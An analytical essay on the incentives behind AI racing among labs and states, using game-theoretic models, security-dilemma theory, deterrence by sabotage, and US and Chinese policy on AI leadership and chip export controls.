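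In the model, there is also a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that everyone shares the catastrophe. It doesn't require enmity, so a chief executive who warns of disaster while racing toward AGI doesn't necessarily want to be first for its own sake.

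*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of AI labs' hurry comes from the prize. In its model, three labs go through a takeoff, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When the labs race, that share is 50%, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximized their combined payoff would cut the share to 0.06%, nearly a halt, which would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

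The labs race because each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds, with the other two bearing the rest, and because each can improve its odds of winning the prize by arriving early. To separate these effects, Gan considers a version in which the labs still choose their own speeds but win the prize by lottery. The takeoff then lasts 55 months and the risk is 12%. The lottery alone therefore lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the 69-point reduction under the common rule.

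The contest looks less important if each lab first counts all the danger it creates. The risk then falls to 33% even though the labs still compete, so removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. Averaged over the two orders, its share is 65%. The order matters less for speed. By the model's formula for arrival dates, removing the contest accounts for about 37 of the 51 extra months if it is done first and 32 if it is done second.

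These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 50% research share is an assumption. Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs choose that share, and so attributes to the contest everything the other forces can't explain. If the full-speed risk is 25%, the contest's average share of the reduction falls to 44%. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no strength of contest fits the assumed 50%, because the labs would already race harder than that without the contest.

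The size of the prize matters a great deal. In the main case, the prize is worth three times what each lab keeps even if it loses. A winning lab therefore ends up with 4 units, a losing lab with 1, and every lab with 0 after a catastrophe. Dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.25 and 0, the payoffs of a team with an enmity of 0.75. The same conversion works for other prizes, with the strength of the contest held fixed:

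| Prize compared with what each lab keeps | Equivalent enmity | Computing power spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 8% | 49% |
| Three times | 0.75 | 50% | 75% |
| Nine times | 0.9 | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

A lab that cares only about money can thus behave like a team that sees a rival's success as nearly as bad as disaster, so a developer's speed is limited evidence of its preferences.

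The prize also affects what happens when one lab holds back. If one lab in the main case cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals slow from 50% to 35% and the risk falls only to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals would slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model with three labs, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps, and by speeding up if it is less.

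Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their research findings at once, because none could then get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would bear the full danger of its own work. A lab that cared about being first for its own sake would have an extra reason to keep some findings secret, which would partly restore the race.

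## Seeking a lead out of fear: the security dilemma

A government can race for a technology out of fear of what a rival would do with it, even if it doesn't care about rank or profit. It may act just like a government that wants to be first, but different offers would satisfy it.

The political scientist John Herz described this problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought a world split between two nuclear-armed blocs was an extreme case of a much older problem that arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority. Each group gathers power because it fears the others, so the competition can continue even if none of them is aggressive.

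*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so no one gains by leaving if the others are sure to stay. But if a hunter doubts that the others will stay, he will chase the rabbit, and telling them about his doubts makes them doubt him.

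States have other reasons to doubt one another's intentions. A government that is content today can't bind its successors. States also seize land and resources to protect what they already have, which alarms their neighbours. And a weapon that protects its owner can also threaten other states. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary argued that Germany had nothing to fear from the Royal Navy, because no naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis notes that the Germans knew their colonies and trade were vulnerable to that navy.

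Fear can also narrow the choices that officials consider. A 1903 British army memorandum on rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did. Being the only side without a railway was by far the worst outcome, so the memorandum favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. Anyone who argues that the United States must build superintelligence because otherwise China will is also leaving out the possibility that neither does.

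According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is how badly a state suffers if it holds back and its rival doesn't. American opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb thought their country could tolerate the Soviet Union getting ahead for a while. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The two camps could disagree without caring about rank. If the first superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, holding back while a rival builds it would be about as harmful as possible, and fear alone is enough to explain a race.

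### Offence, defence and advanced AI

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage, roughly whether it is easier to take an opponent's territory and destroy its forces than to protect one's own. The other is whether offensive and defensive weapons look different, so that a state can arm for defence without seeming to prepare an attack. Together they give four situations:

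| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | A state can protect itself only by threatening others, and can't show that it means no harm | States alarm one another, but modest forces keep each of them safe |
| **Offence and defence look different** | Peaceful states can identify one another, but an aggressor has a good chance of success | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

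In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser stresses that the danger therefore varies by place and over time, even though the lack of a world government is constant.

Whether advanced AI would favour attack or defence is disputed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists several "superweapons" that AI might produce and that would favour an attacker, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, or sensors that could find nuclear submarines and mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues add new biological weapons, but also note that AI might make some nuclear forces harder to destroy. *Against racing to AGI* mentions the view that military strength will still depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build, and calls the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity unknown.

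The second variable is less encouraging. A missile shield looks defensive, but a state with a perfect one could attack without fearing retaliation. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help fix or exploit them. Superintelligence is even more general. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a way to speed up all military innovation, so a state can't build only the defensive part.

Research on controlling AI is easier to recognize as harmless, because no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare sharing AI control methods to an American decision during the Cold War to tell the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing may reassure a rival about accidents, but it gives the rival little evidence of what a state will do with an AI that it controls perfectly.

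### How much power makes a state safe

Realists disagree about how much power a frightened state will want. Kenneth Waltz, whose view is called defensive realism, held in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states want above all to keep their position, and that a state that grows too strong frightens others into joining forces against it. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, replied in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be sure how much power will be enough, or what its neighbours will want in ten years, so its safest course is to gain as much power as it can, and ideally to dominate.

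Mearsheimer thought no state was likely to dominate the world, mainly because it is so hard to send armies across oceans to conquer other great powers. A superintelligence that could disarm every rival would remove that obstacle. His theory would then predict a struggle for sole control among states that want only to survive.

The disagreement can be expressed in terms of v, the value of parity. Suppose a state cares only about its safety. Sole control is worth 1 to it because nobody could threaten it, and subordination is worth 0 because it would have no protection. Then v is the state's estimate of the chance that parity will keep it safe. A state that reasons like a defensive realist might put this at 0.9, and one that reasons like an offensive realist at 0.4. The second state would prefer an even lottery between sole control and subordination to parity, but only because it doesn't trust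 parity to last. Anything that made parity more secure would raise v for this state, but not for a state that finds a tie humiliating.

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller thought that both kinds of realist overlooked motives other than security. He asked why states that wanted only security would fear one another, and reasoned that some must want more, or that others must at least suspect them of it. He pointed to prestige and high position, which, unlike security, states can't all have at once.

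Suspicion may be enough to start a race, because a peaceful state can't know what a rival will do later. But Schweller's point still matters for AI, because a single government that really wanted to be first could frighten several others into racing, and an observer would see them all doing the same thing. Hendrycks and colleagues write that strategic competition comes from the need to protect national interests rather than a desire for dominance, but they offer this as a starting point, without evidence about particular states.

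### Powell's reply to Grieco

Grieco built the concern for relative gains into states' utility functions, as the weight k. Powell objected in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that this concern comes from the threat of war rather than from states' preferences. The states in his model care only about their own economic welfare, but they refuse some deals that would enrich a rival more than themselves because the rival could use its gains to attack. They accept the same deals when war is too costly to be worth considering.

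In a simple example not taken from Powell, two states each have 100 units and care only about how many they end up with, so k is 0. An agreement would give one state 30 more units and the other 70 more. Suppose the richer state would then have a 90% chance of winning a war.

1. If a war would destroy 20% of everything, the richer state would expect 0.9 × 300 × 0.8 = 216 units from fighting, which is more than its 170.
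2. The poorer state would have to hand over at least 46 units to prevent an attack. That would leave it with at most 84, which is less than the 100 it has without the agreement, so it refuses.
3. If a war would destroy half of everything, the richer state would expect only 135 units from fighting. It would leave its neighbour alone, and the poorer state would gladly accept the agreement and its 130 units.

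The poorer state's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the cost of war has changed. An observer who assumed Grieco's utility function would conclude that k had fallen.

Grieco also traced the concern for relative gains to security, so he and Powell disagree mainly about where that motive belongs in a model. If k is a taste, the concern should persist when the danger passes, but if Powell is right, it should fade as force becomes less useful. A frightened state would then accept a smaller share of a shared AI as long as the other side couldn't turn its larger share into weapons. Powell's model shows that fear is enough to produce the concern, but it can't show that real governments have no taste for rank as well.

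### The trust dilemma

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence say that the United States needs it first because it would be intolerable for an adversary to have it, not because the country wants hegemony. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts that this is their motive, and therefore assumes that states are rational, know what superintelligence could do, and put their own survival first. It argues that a race is foolish under these same assumptions.

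If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear-armed rival, the rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was complete. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because the rival could keep pace if its spies got in and would have more reason to attack if they didn't. A decisive lead would also have to come from a sudden leap in capability, which is when people are most likely to lose control of the system. Finally, the few people who controlled the system could overturn democracy at home.

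The paper concludes that states face a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. Holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is more than one-ninth (about 11%) likely to do the same.

That bar of 11% is very low, but it depends on the payoffs. If being left behind is worth −10 instead of 0, the confidence a state needs rises to 58%. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red".

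A concern for rank raises the bar too. With Grieco's function applied to the original payoffs, the required confidence is (1 + 2k)/9:

| What the state minds | Confidence it needs that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff only (k = 0) | 11% |
| Its own payoff, with defeat worth −10 | 58% |
| The gap as well, with k = 1 | 33% |
| The gap as well, with k = 3 | 78% |
| The gap as well, with k above 4 | no confidence is enough |

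Fear and rank-seeking look alike in the middle of the table but not at the end. A state that only fears being left behind will hold back if it is certain its rival will too, however strong its fear, because it gets 10 from mutual restraint and only 2 from racing alone. For a rank-seeking state with k above 4, racing alone is worth more than 10, so it races even against a rival it knows to be harmless. Better verification can therefore stop a state from racing out of fear, but not out of a strong enough wish to be ahead.

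*Against racing to AGI* reaches the trust dilemma in stages. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. It then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, because of risks such as war and loss of control, and the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. With these payoffs, a state that is sure its rival will hold back is indifferent between racing and holding back, and any doubt makes racing the better choice. Restraint becomes attractive only with the last change, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation would bring further benefits.

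The paper's numbers are meant to show only the order of the outcomes. Even so, its case against racing depends heavily on whether cooperation can deliver those benefits. The case could also fail if states care about rank, because with the final payoffs any k above two thirds turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

A lead in advanced AI may not be enough to dominate rivals. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that a developer might need to be many steps ahead before its lead became decisive, and that a lead of that size would be hard to keep. A rival could steal a model, copy much of its ability by training on its answers, or sabotage the project. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand the best-funded state spies.

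Rendall and colleagues warn that in a race between the United States and China, one side may be overtaken, the competition may lead to war, or AI may escape human control. In discussing the risk of war, they add some ways fear could escalate. A state might enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already crippled its forces. A weaker state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch its missiles, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

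The danger of being overtaken is a weaker argument against racing, because a state that stays out can be overtaken as well. The argument works only if the race hasn't really begun and a state that starts one would draw in a rival that would otherwise have held back. Rendall and colleagues argue this, partly because they see less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They say only that China doesn't appear to be racing in public, so a frightened government could still suspect that it is racing in private.

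Whether a state can rule that out depends on what it can observe. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic, arguing that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see and would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This differs from Jervis's distinction, since inspectors might identify a superintelligence project at once and still not know whether its owner meant to attack anyone. The paper concedes that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

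### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using states' fear of one another rather than trying to remove it. Their regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If any state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, and this threat is meant to deter every state from trying. The sabotage could start with covert operations that degrade model training and go as far as physical attacks on data centers. They believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position, and that governments can make it more stable by spelling out how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and letting others see more of what happens inside.

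Unlike reassurance, the threat of sabotage could also restrain a state that wants to be first. Take a state with k = 5 in the game from *The Manhattan Trap*. Racing alone is worth 12 to it and mutual restraint is worth 10, so it races even if it has nothing to fear. If sabotage had an even chance of returning it to the outcome in which both race, which is worth 1, trying to race alone would be worth 6.5 on average, less than mutual restraint, and the state would hold back.

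*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence might buy time but probably wouldn't last. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and a saboteur can't bomb those improvements as it can a data center. If developers learned to protect their systems against hackers and spies, only missiles would still threaten them. A state might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there. Deterrence also works only if each side believes that the other would act. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they allow for exceptions.

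Sabotage also creates a security dilemma. A state that plants malicious code in a rival's data centers to stop a future bid for dominance can use the same code to begin an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states adopt AI-enabled weapons and manufacture advanced chips at home. These steps may be prudent, but a nervous rival could easily read them as a bid for the lead.

### Four tests

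A party that seeks safety might think a balance of power provides it, or might trust only dominance. Another party might simply hate being behind, or might want to be first. These motives are hard to see, but frightened and rank-seeking parties should respond differently to four kinds of offer or event.

| Test | Seeks safety through balance | Seeks safety through dominance | Hates being behind | Wants to be first |
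|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it accept verified parity? | Yes | Only if its chance of dominance is poor | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Does it stop at a sufficient lead? | Yes | No | Yes, and it needs no lead | Only once nobody can catch up |
| Does it pay to lower a rival's harmless gains? | No | No | Only while it is behind | Yes, if they threaten its place |
| Does it still want the lead once it is safe? | No | No | No, but it won't accept second place | Yes |

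A party that accepts verified parity and keeps to it is probably not set on being first. A refusal is harder to interpret. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that states often avoid arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose their defences. A frightened state may refuse for that reason, or because parity wouldn't keep it safe if whoever struck first would win. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that a state wants to be first unless the offer included inspections it could tolerate and some protection against surprise attack.

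A frightened state may keep increasing the lead it considers sufficient. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years his generals found a new region to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that "those gateways are getting further and further away from India". How a party uses its lead may reveal more about its motives than how large a lead it wants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could use some of its lead to make AI safe. A government or company that did slow down for this purpose would show that it valued the lead as a means. One that kept postponing the slowdown might value the lead itself, or it might fear that its rival was closer than it seemed.

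Fear can also lead a party to give up something to make a rival worse off, so the test works best on a rival's gains that are hard to turn into weapons, such as a treatment for a disease. Few gains meet this condition perfectly, because a healthier and richer country can also support a larger army.

Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Austria had strong neighbours and tried to police the politics of other countries. Britain, protected by the sea and by stable politics at home, could ignore small wars and minor changes of territory on the Continent, as Powell's argument would lead one to expect of a state with little to fear. Yet even a fairly safe state can have practical reasons to stay ahead. Britain kept a navy that could menace any country with a coast, and said it needed one to protect its shipping.

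No government is likely to feel completely safe from a rival's AI, so this test needs a substitute, such as looking at how a state reacts when a close ally takes the lead in some part of the technology. If the state objects to a rival's lead but not to the same lead held by an ally, fear is the more likely explanation. If it objects to both, it may want the top rank for itself or just the commercial benefits.

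## What governments say and do about leading in AI

As far as the public record shows, no government has had to respond to an offer of verified parity in advanced AI, so evidence about motives has to come from what officials say and what their governments then do. Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence than statements, because a strategy document also has to please legislators, generals and allies. Both can bear on the four tests of whether a party would accept verified parity, stop at a sufficient lead, give something up to reduce a rival's harmless gains, and still want the lead once it was safe.

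Most of the evidence concerns the United States, which publishes its AI strategy at length and controls exports of the chips that most leading AI systems run on.

### From a fixed lead to the largest possible one

In 2018 Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to guide policymakers. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google and later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the commission, in its final report, urged the government to spend billions of dollars on AI and said the country had to win its competition with China.

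According to the South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, the commission wanted the United States to be two generations ahead of China in chips. The commission also warned against a broad technological break with China, which could deprive American universities and companies of scarce scientific talent.

A government that wants a two-generation lead in chips has no reason to object when China's chips improve, as long as American chips improve just as fast. This target would suit a state that feels safe with a modest lead, or chipmakers that want to keep their Chinese customers, but not a state that wants the widest possible gap.

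A year and a half later, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, abandoned the fixed margin (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said that the United States had used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

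The two policies start out the same and then diverge. Suppose that each generation of chips is twice as fast as the last, that China can't make comparable chips itself, and that the best chip it can buy today is two generations old. Under the sliding scale, the limit on sales rises with each new American generation. Under the other policy, it stays where it is:

| Newest American chip | Best chip for China, sliding scale | American advantage | Best chip for China, frozen limit | American advantage |
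|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 10 | Generation 8 | 4 times | Generation 8 | 4 times |
| Generation 11 | Generation 9 | 4 times | Generation 8 | 8 times |
| Generation 12 | Generation 10 | 4 times | Generation 8 | 16 times |
| Generation 13 | Generation 11 | 4 times | Generation 8 | 32 times |

Three weeks after the speech, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips above a fixed performance level and of equipment for making advanced chips. The level stayed the same as American chips improved, so the rule worked like the frozen limit.

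Linear returns can't easily explain limits on chip exports, since they give a party no reason to care how many chips its rival buys. Profit doesn't explain the limits well either, because they reduced American chipmakers' sales, although they may have shielded American AI developers from Chinese competitors. The remaining explanations are fear and a desire for rank.

Sullivan explained the change as a response to a threat. He said that a couple of generations was no longer enough in "the strategic environment we are in today", and that the country faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". A government's estimate of a danger can change within a few years more easily than its desire to be first, and a government that had always wanted the widest possible lead would have had no reason to settle for two generations. This fits Powell's model, which predicts that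 a state will care more about its rival's gains as it comes to fear how the rival could use them.

But Sullivan did not say how large a lead would be enough. If he meant it literally, the government no longer sought safety in a balance of power, at least in chips. It might have concluded that only dominance was safe, or it might have wanted first place for its own sake. Or it might still have had a sufficient lead in mind but kept raising the figure, as British generals kept finding new gateways to India to guard.

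He also gave a practical reason for wanting a larger lead in some technologies than in others. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers", and suggested that 80% of the country's success might depend on 20% of its technologies. Better chips help design weapons, medicines and even better chips, so a small advantage in them can turn into a large one elsewhere. Someone with no interest in rank could want a wide lead in chips for this reason alone.

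The speech also gives some evidence about how the US government views Chinese gains that do little to threaten American security, such as progress in clean energy. Sullivan wanted the United States to lead in that field as well, but the means he described were subsidies and investment at home. His example of what export controls could do was that sanctions had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in its military equipment. A government that minded every Chinese gain equally would have wanted to slow China's solar industry as well as its data centers. The speech is therefore fairly good evidence against a general wish to keep China down, but weaker evidence about AI, where almost no gain is plainly harmless.

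### Leadership, preeminence and dominance

Biden gave a fuller explanation of why the United States should lead in AI in October 2024, in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He warned that the government risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with "responsible speed". He wrote that losing the technological edge would harm national security and weaken human rights and democratic norms worldwide. He expected that keeping it would bring economic growth, help the country avoid surprises, and allow like-minded countries to deal with accidents and misuse together.

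These are all reasons to want a lead for the sake of something else, but other passages in the 2024 White House memorandum treat first place as a goal in itself. Biden wrote that the country would measure its success partly by "the preeminence of United States technology and innovation". He wanted it to be the world's most attractive destination for talent and to have the world's most sophisticated computing facilities. Those comparisons include allies such as Japan as well as rivals, so fear of China alone does not explain them.

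Pride is one explanation for talk of preeminence, but there are also practical ones. Researchers and investors tend to gather where the best facilities are, so a country may have to be first to keep its own. Biden also thought that competitors might soon spend more on research than American companies could match without government help. A politician asking for money therefore has good reason to talk about preeminence, whether or not he cares about it.

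President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. The administration described a race for global dominance and compared it to the space race. The comparison suggests a concern with status, since the first Moon landing brought the United States far more prestige than income or territory. But the plan gave practical reasons for winning, arguing that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. It also called for America's allies to win alongside the United States. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summed up the plan as a call to remove burdensome regulations that hinder America's ability to lead.

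Trump issued two more directives in June 2026. In an executive order published in the Federal Register (2026), he promised cybersecurity work to strengthen national security and "our global AI dominance". In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), he replaced Biden's memorandum and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

The second phrase sounds much like a decisive strategic advantage, but the orders that follow are more ordinary. Trump gave agencies 120 days to speed up their purchases of advanced models, because government staff had worse AI than the public could buy. He also ordered training courses, common testing methods, a plan for secure computing facilities, and help for companies in guarding against spies. The memorandum does not mention superintelligence, and "decisive" probably meant good enough to win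 a war.

The word "enduring" is harder to explain away. A state that wanted a sufficient lead could say how large it needed to be, but one that wants a lasting lead must keep extending it for as long as its rivals improve. The promise is equally consistent with a state that trusts only dominance and one that would hate to lose first place.

Biden's memorandum called for the United States to outdo the whole world in AI, while Trump's 2026 memorandum names only adversaries and strategic competitors. Biden also made a framework for international AI governance one of his three objectives, but Trump dropped that objective. The diplomatic task in Trump's memorandum is to share intelligence with allies about foreign AI that threatens the United States. Neither president proposed parity with China or any other terms for dividing control of advanced AI.

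*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the directives as a move toward a more cautious and "custodial" stance by an administration that had at first given technology companies a relatively free hand. Greater caution about its own AI does not necessarily make a government more willing to share the lead.

Most of these phrases fit more than one motive:

| Stated aim | If the motive is fear | If the motive is profit | If the motive is rank |
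|---|---|---|---|
| The largest possible lead in chips (Sullivan, 2022) | No fixed margin is sure to be enough | Poor fit, because export controls cost sales | A wider gap is better in itself |
| Preeminence in technology (Biden, 2024) | It prevents unpleasant surprises | It attracts talent and investment | Being first is a measure of success |
| A decisive and enduring advantage (Trump, 2026) | An adversary that can't catch up can't attack | The military buys from American companies | Nobody ever takes first place away |
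| Global AI dominance (Trump, 2026) | Others depend on American technology | American companies win the world's customers | The country stands above all others |

Sullivan's policy is the only one of the four that is hard to explain by a desire for profit, and he acted on it. Governments' actions therefore help more than their language in telling the motives apart, even though that language has become more aggressive over the years.

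### Selling a rival the older chips

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 was a powerful chip but no longer Nvidia's best. Eleven months later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under license (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump has said that he wants China to get only "older chips" and would be fine with its getting none (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

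So an administration that promised dominance had returned to something like the sliding scale, which the previous administration had abandoned while using milder language. If officials' words were a good guide to how much they minded China's gains, we would expect the policies to have been the other way round.

Profit is the obvious explanation, since Nvidia wanted the sales and the government wanted its share of the proceeds. Trump gave another reason, that China makes chips too: "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." A government's export rules can therefore reflect its beliefs about how well a ban would work as well as its preferences.

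Suppose a ban costs the United States 10 units in lost sales and costs China y units. Under Grieco's function, the ban is worthwhile when the value the United States places on China's loss, ky, is greater than the cost of its own, 10(1 + k), which means

k > 10/(y − 10)

If China can't replace the chips and loses 40 units, a ban is justified for any k, the weight a government puts on relative gains, above one third. If China soon makes most of the chips itself and loses only 12, k has to be above 5. If it loses 10 or less, no k is high enough. A government's decision to ban or sell the chips therefore doesn't by itself show how much it minds China's gains, because the decision also depends on how much it expects a ban to hurt China.

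Members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about selling American chips to China. According to KJZZ, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored the sales, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hawkish. Bessent also told an interviewer that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", which would make a ban more likely to work. The two may have wanted the same thing and disagreed about how soon Chinese factories could catch up. Or Lutnick may have cared more about exports, which are his department's responsibility.

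The Commerce Department also tightened the rules on November 16, 2026, AsiaOne reported, with new restrictions that cover data centers outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A chip ban does little if the buyer can use the same chips over the internet, and Bessent expected the new rules to prevent this. The department acted three days before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, which suggests that it valued the restrictions more than a smooth summit.

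Licensing the H200 is mild evidence against a winner-take-all preference. A government that thought a close second was hardly better than last would presumably be reluctant to sell its main rival a tool for catching up, whatever it expected the rival to build later. The November rules suggest that the government still wanted a gap but was willing to earn money from chips it thought were safely behind.

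Fear of China explains less about how Trump treats other countries. He said in November that the government would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried. Such a rule would apply in allied countries too, and a state that treats an ally's gains like a rival's may want to rank first. But a president may also want construction jobs and tax revenue at home, and may worry that models are easier to steal from foreign sites. Until these motives can be separated, the data center policy shows only that fear of an adversary isn't the sole motive.

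The government's position also depends on companies it doesn't own. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on non-military AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025 and American private investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, more than thirty times as much. The American lead rests mostly on money that investors put in for profit. The government can still deny the technology to others, which helps explain why its motives are easiest to see in export controls. If it ever wanted to offer China a share, it would have to bind these companies as well as itself.

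### China's plan to lead and its calls to share

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, also published a plan for the country to keep pace with the world's advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas of AI by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is more definite than the American documents because it gives a date. Its goal is also more modest than "dominance", since a main center can have strong competitors.

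The target fits all three motives about as well as the American phrases do. China's government may fear losing the foreign chips and software it depends on, it may want growth from an industry it expects to expand, or it may want first place out of pride because foreign powers were once far ahead of China. The final goal is a ranking, which slightly favors pride as the explanation, though planners in many countries like such targets because they are simple to announce.

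Xi has lately talked more about sharing AI. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that he praised open-source AI, offered to help developing countries, and argued that no single country should develop AI alone at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the Shanghai conference, mostly in the Global South.

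These offers are consistent with a wish to lead. A country that supplies AI to 28 others gains customers, friends, a reputation and a say over the standards they use. Open models also cut into the profits of American companies that charge for theirs. The offers are to share the use of AI, and a partner that runs a Chinese model gets no share of control over the most advanced ones.

A country that is behind would probably recommend sharing even if it valued the outcomes the same way as the leader. Suppose both states value parity at 0.4, and as before a contest has a 10% chance of ruining both sides, which each values at −1. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning when ruin is avoided, the contest is worth 0.53 to it and 0.17 to China, so the United States prefers the contest and China prefers parity. If they swapped places, their preferences would reverse, and their public positions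 might too. Xi's calls for sharing are therefore weak evidence that China cares less about rank than the United States does.

Vladimir Putin's best-known remark on AI is similarly weak evidence of what he wanted. In September 2017 he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, which is a belief about what leadership would bring, not a stated desire for it. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly and that Russia would share what it learned, but this offer was easy to make because Russia had little prospect of winning.

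Countries that can't expect to come first also seek a sufficient position. Segal writes that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea each hope to gain an advantage in some part of the industry, such as chips, energy or talent, so that they depend less on Washington and Beijing. They are like the party that needs only 20 of the 100 units. It's hard to know whether they would still settle for that if they could come first.

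China could want to lead in AI without racing to build general AI. Rendall and colleagues think it doesn't appear to be racing in public, but several American officials have implied that it is doing more. Sullivan said China was willing to devote "nearly limitless resources" to overtaking the United States, and Biden wrote that competitors had made AI a top strategic priority. Segal describes a Chinese program of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of technologies such as AI to the armed forces.

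None of this is specific to general AI. A government could spend heavily on military AI and factory robots without believing that superintelligence is possible. American officials also have a reason to play up the rival's ambitions, since doing so helps them get money from Congress.

The evidence that China is not running a crash AI program comes mainly from where it puts its effort. The Daily Jagran describes an American industry focused on general AI and a Chinese one more concerned with adoption, manufacturing, robotics and affordable open models. In May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had 15%. Yet Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" from China for H200 chips, which he attributed to its effort to build its own chip industry. A state in a crash program might be expected to buy as many as the United States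 would sell, to close the gap as fast as it could.

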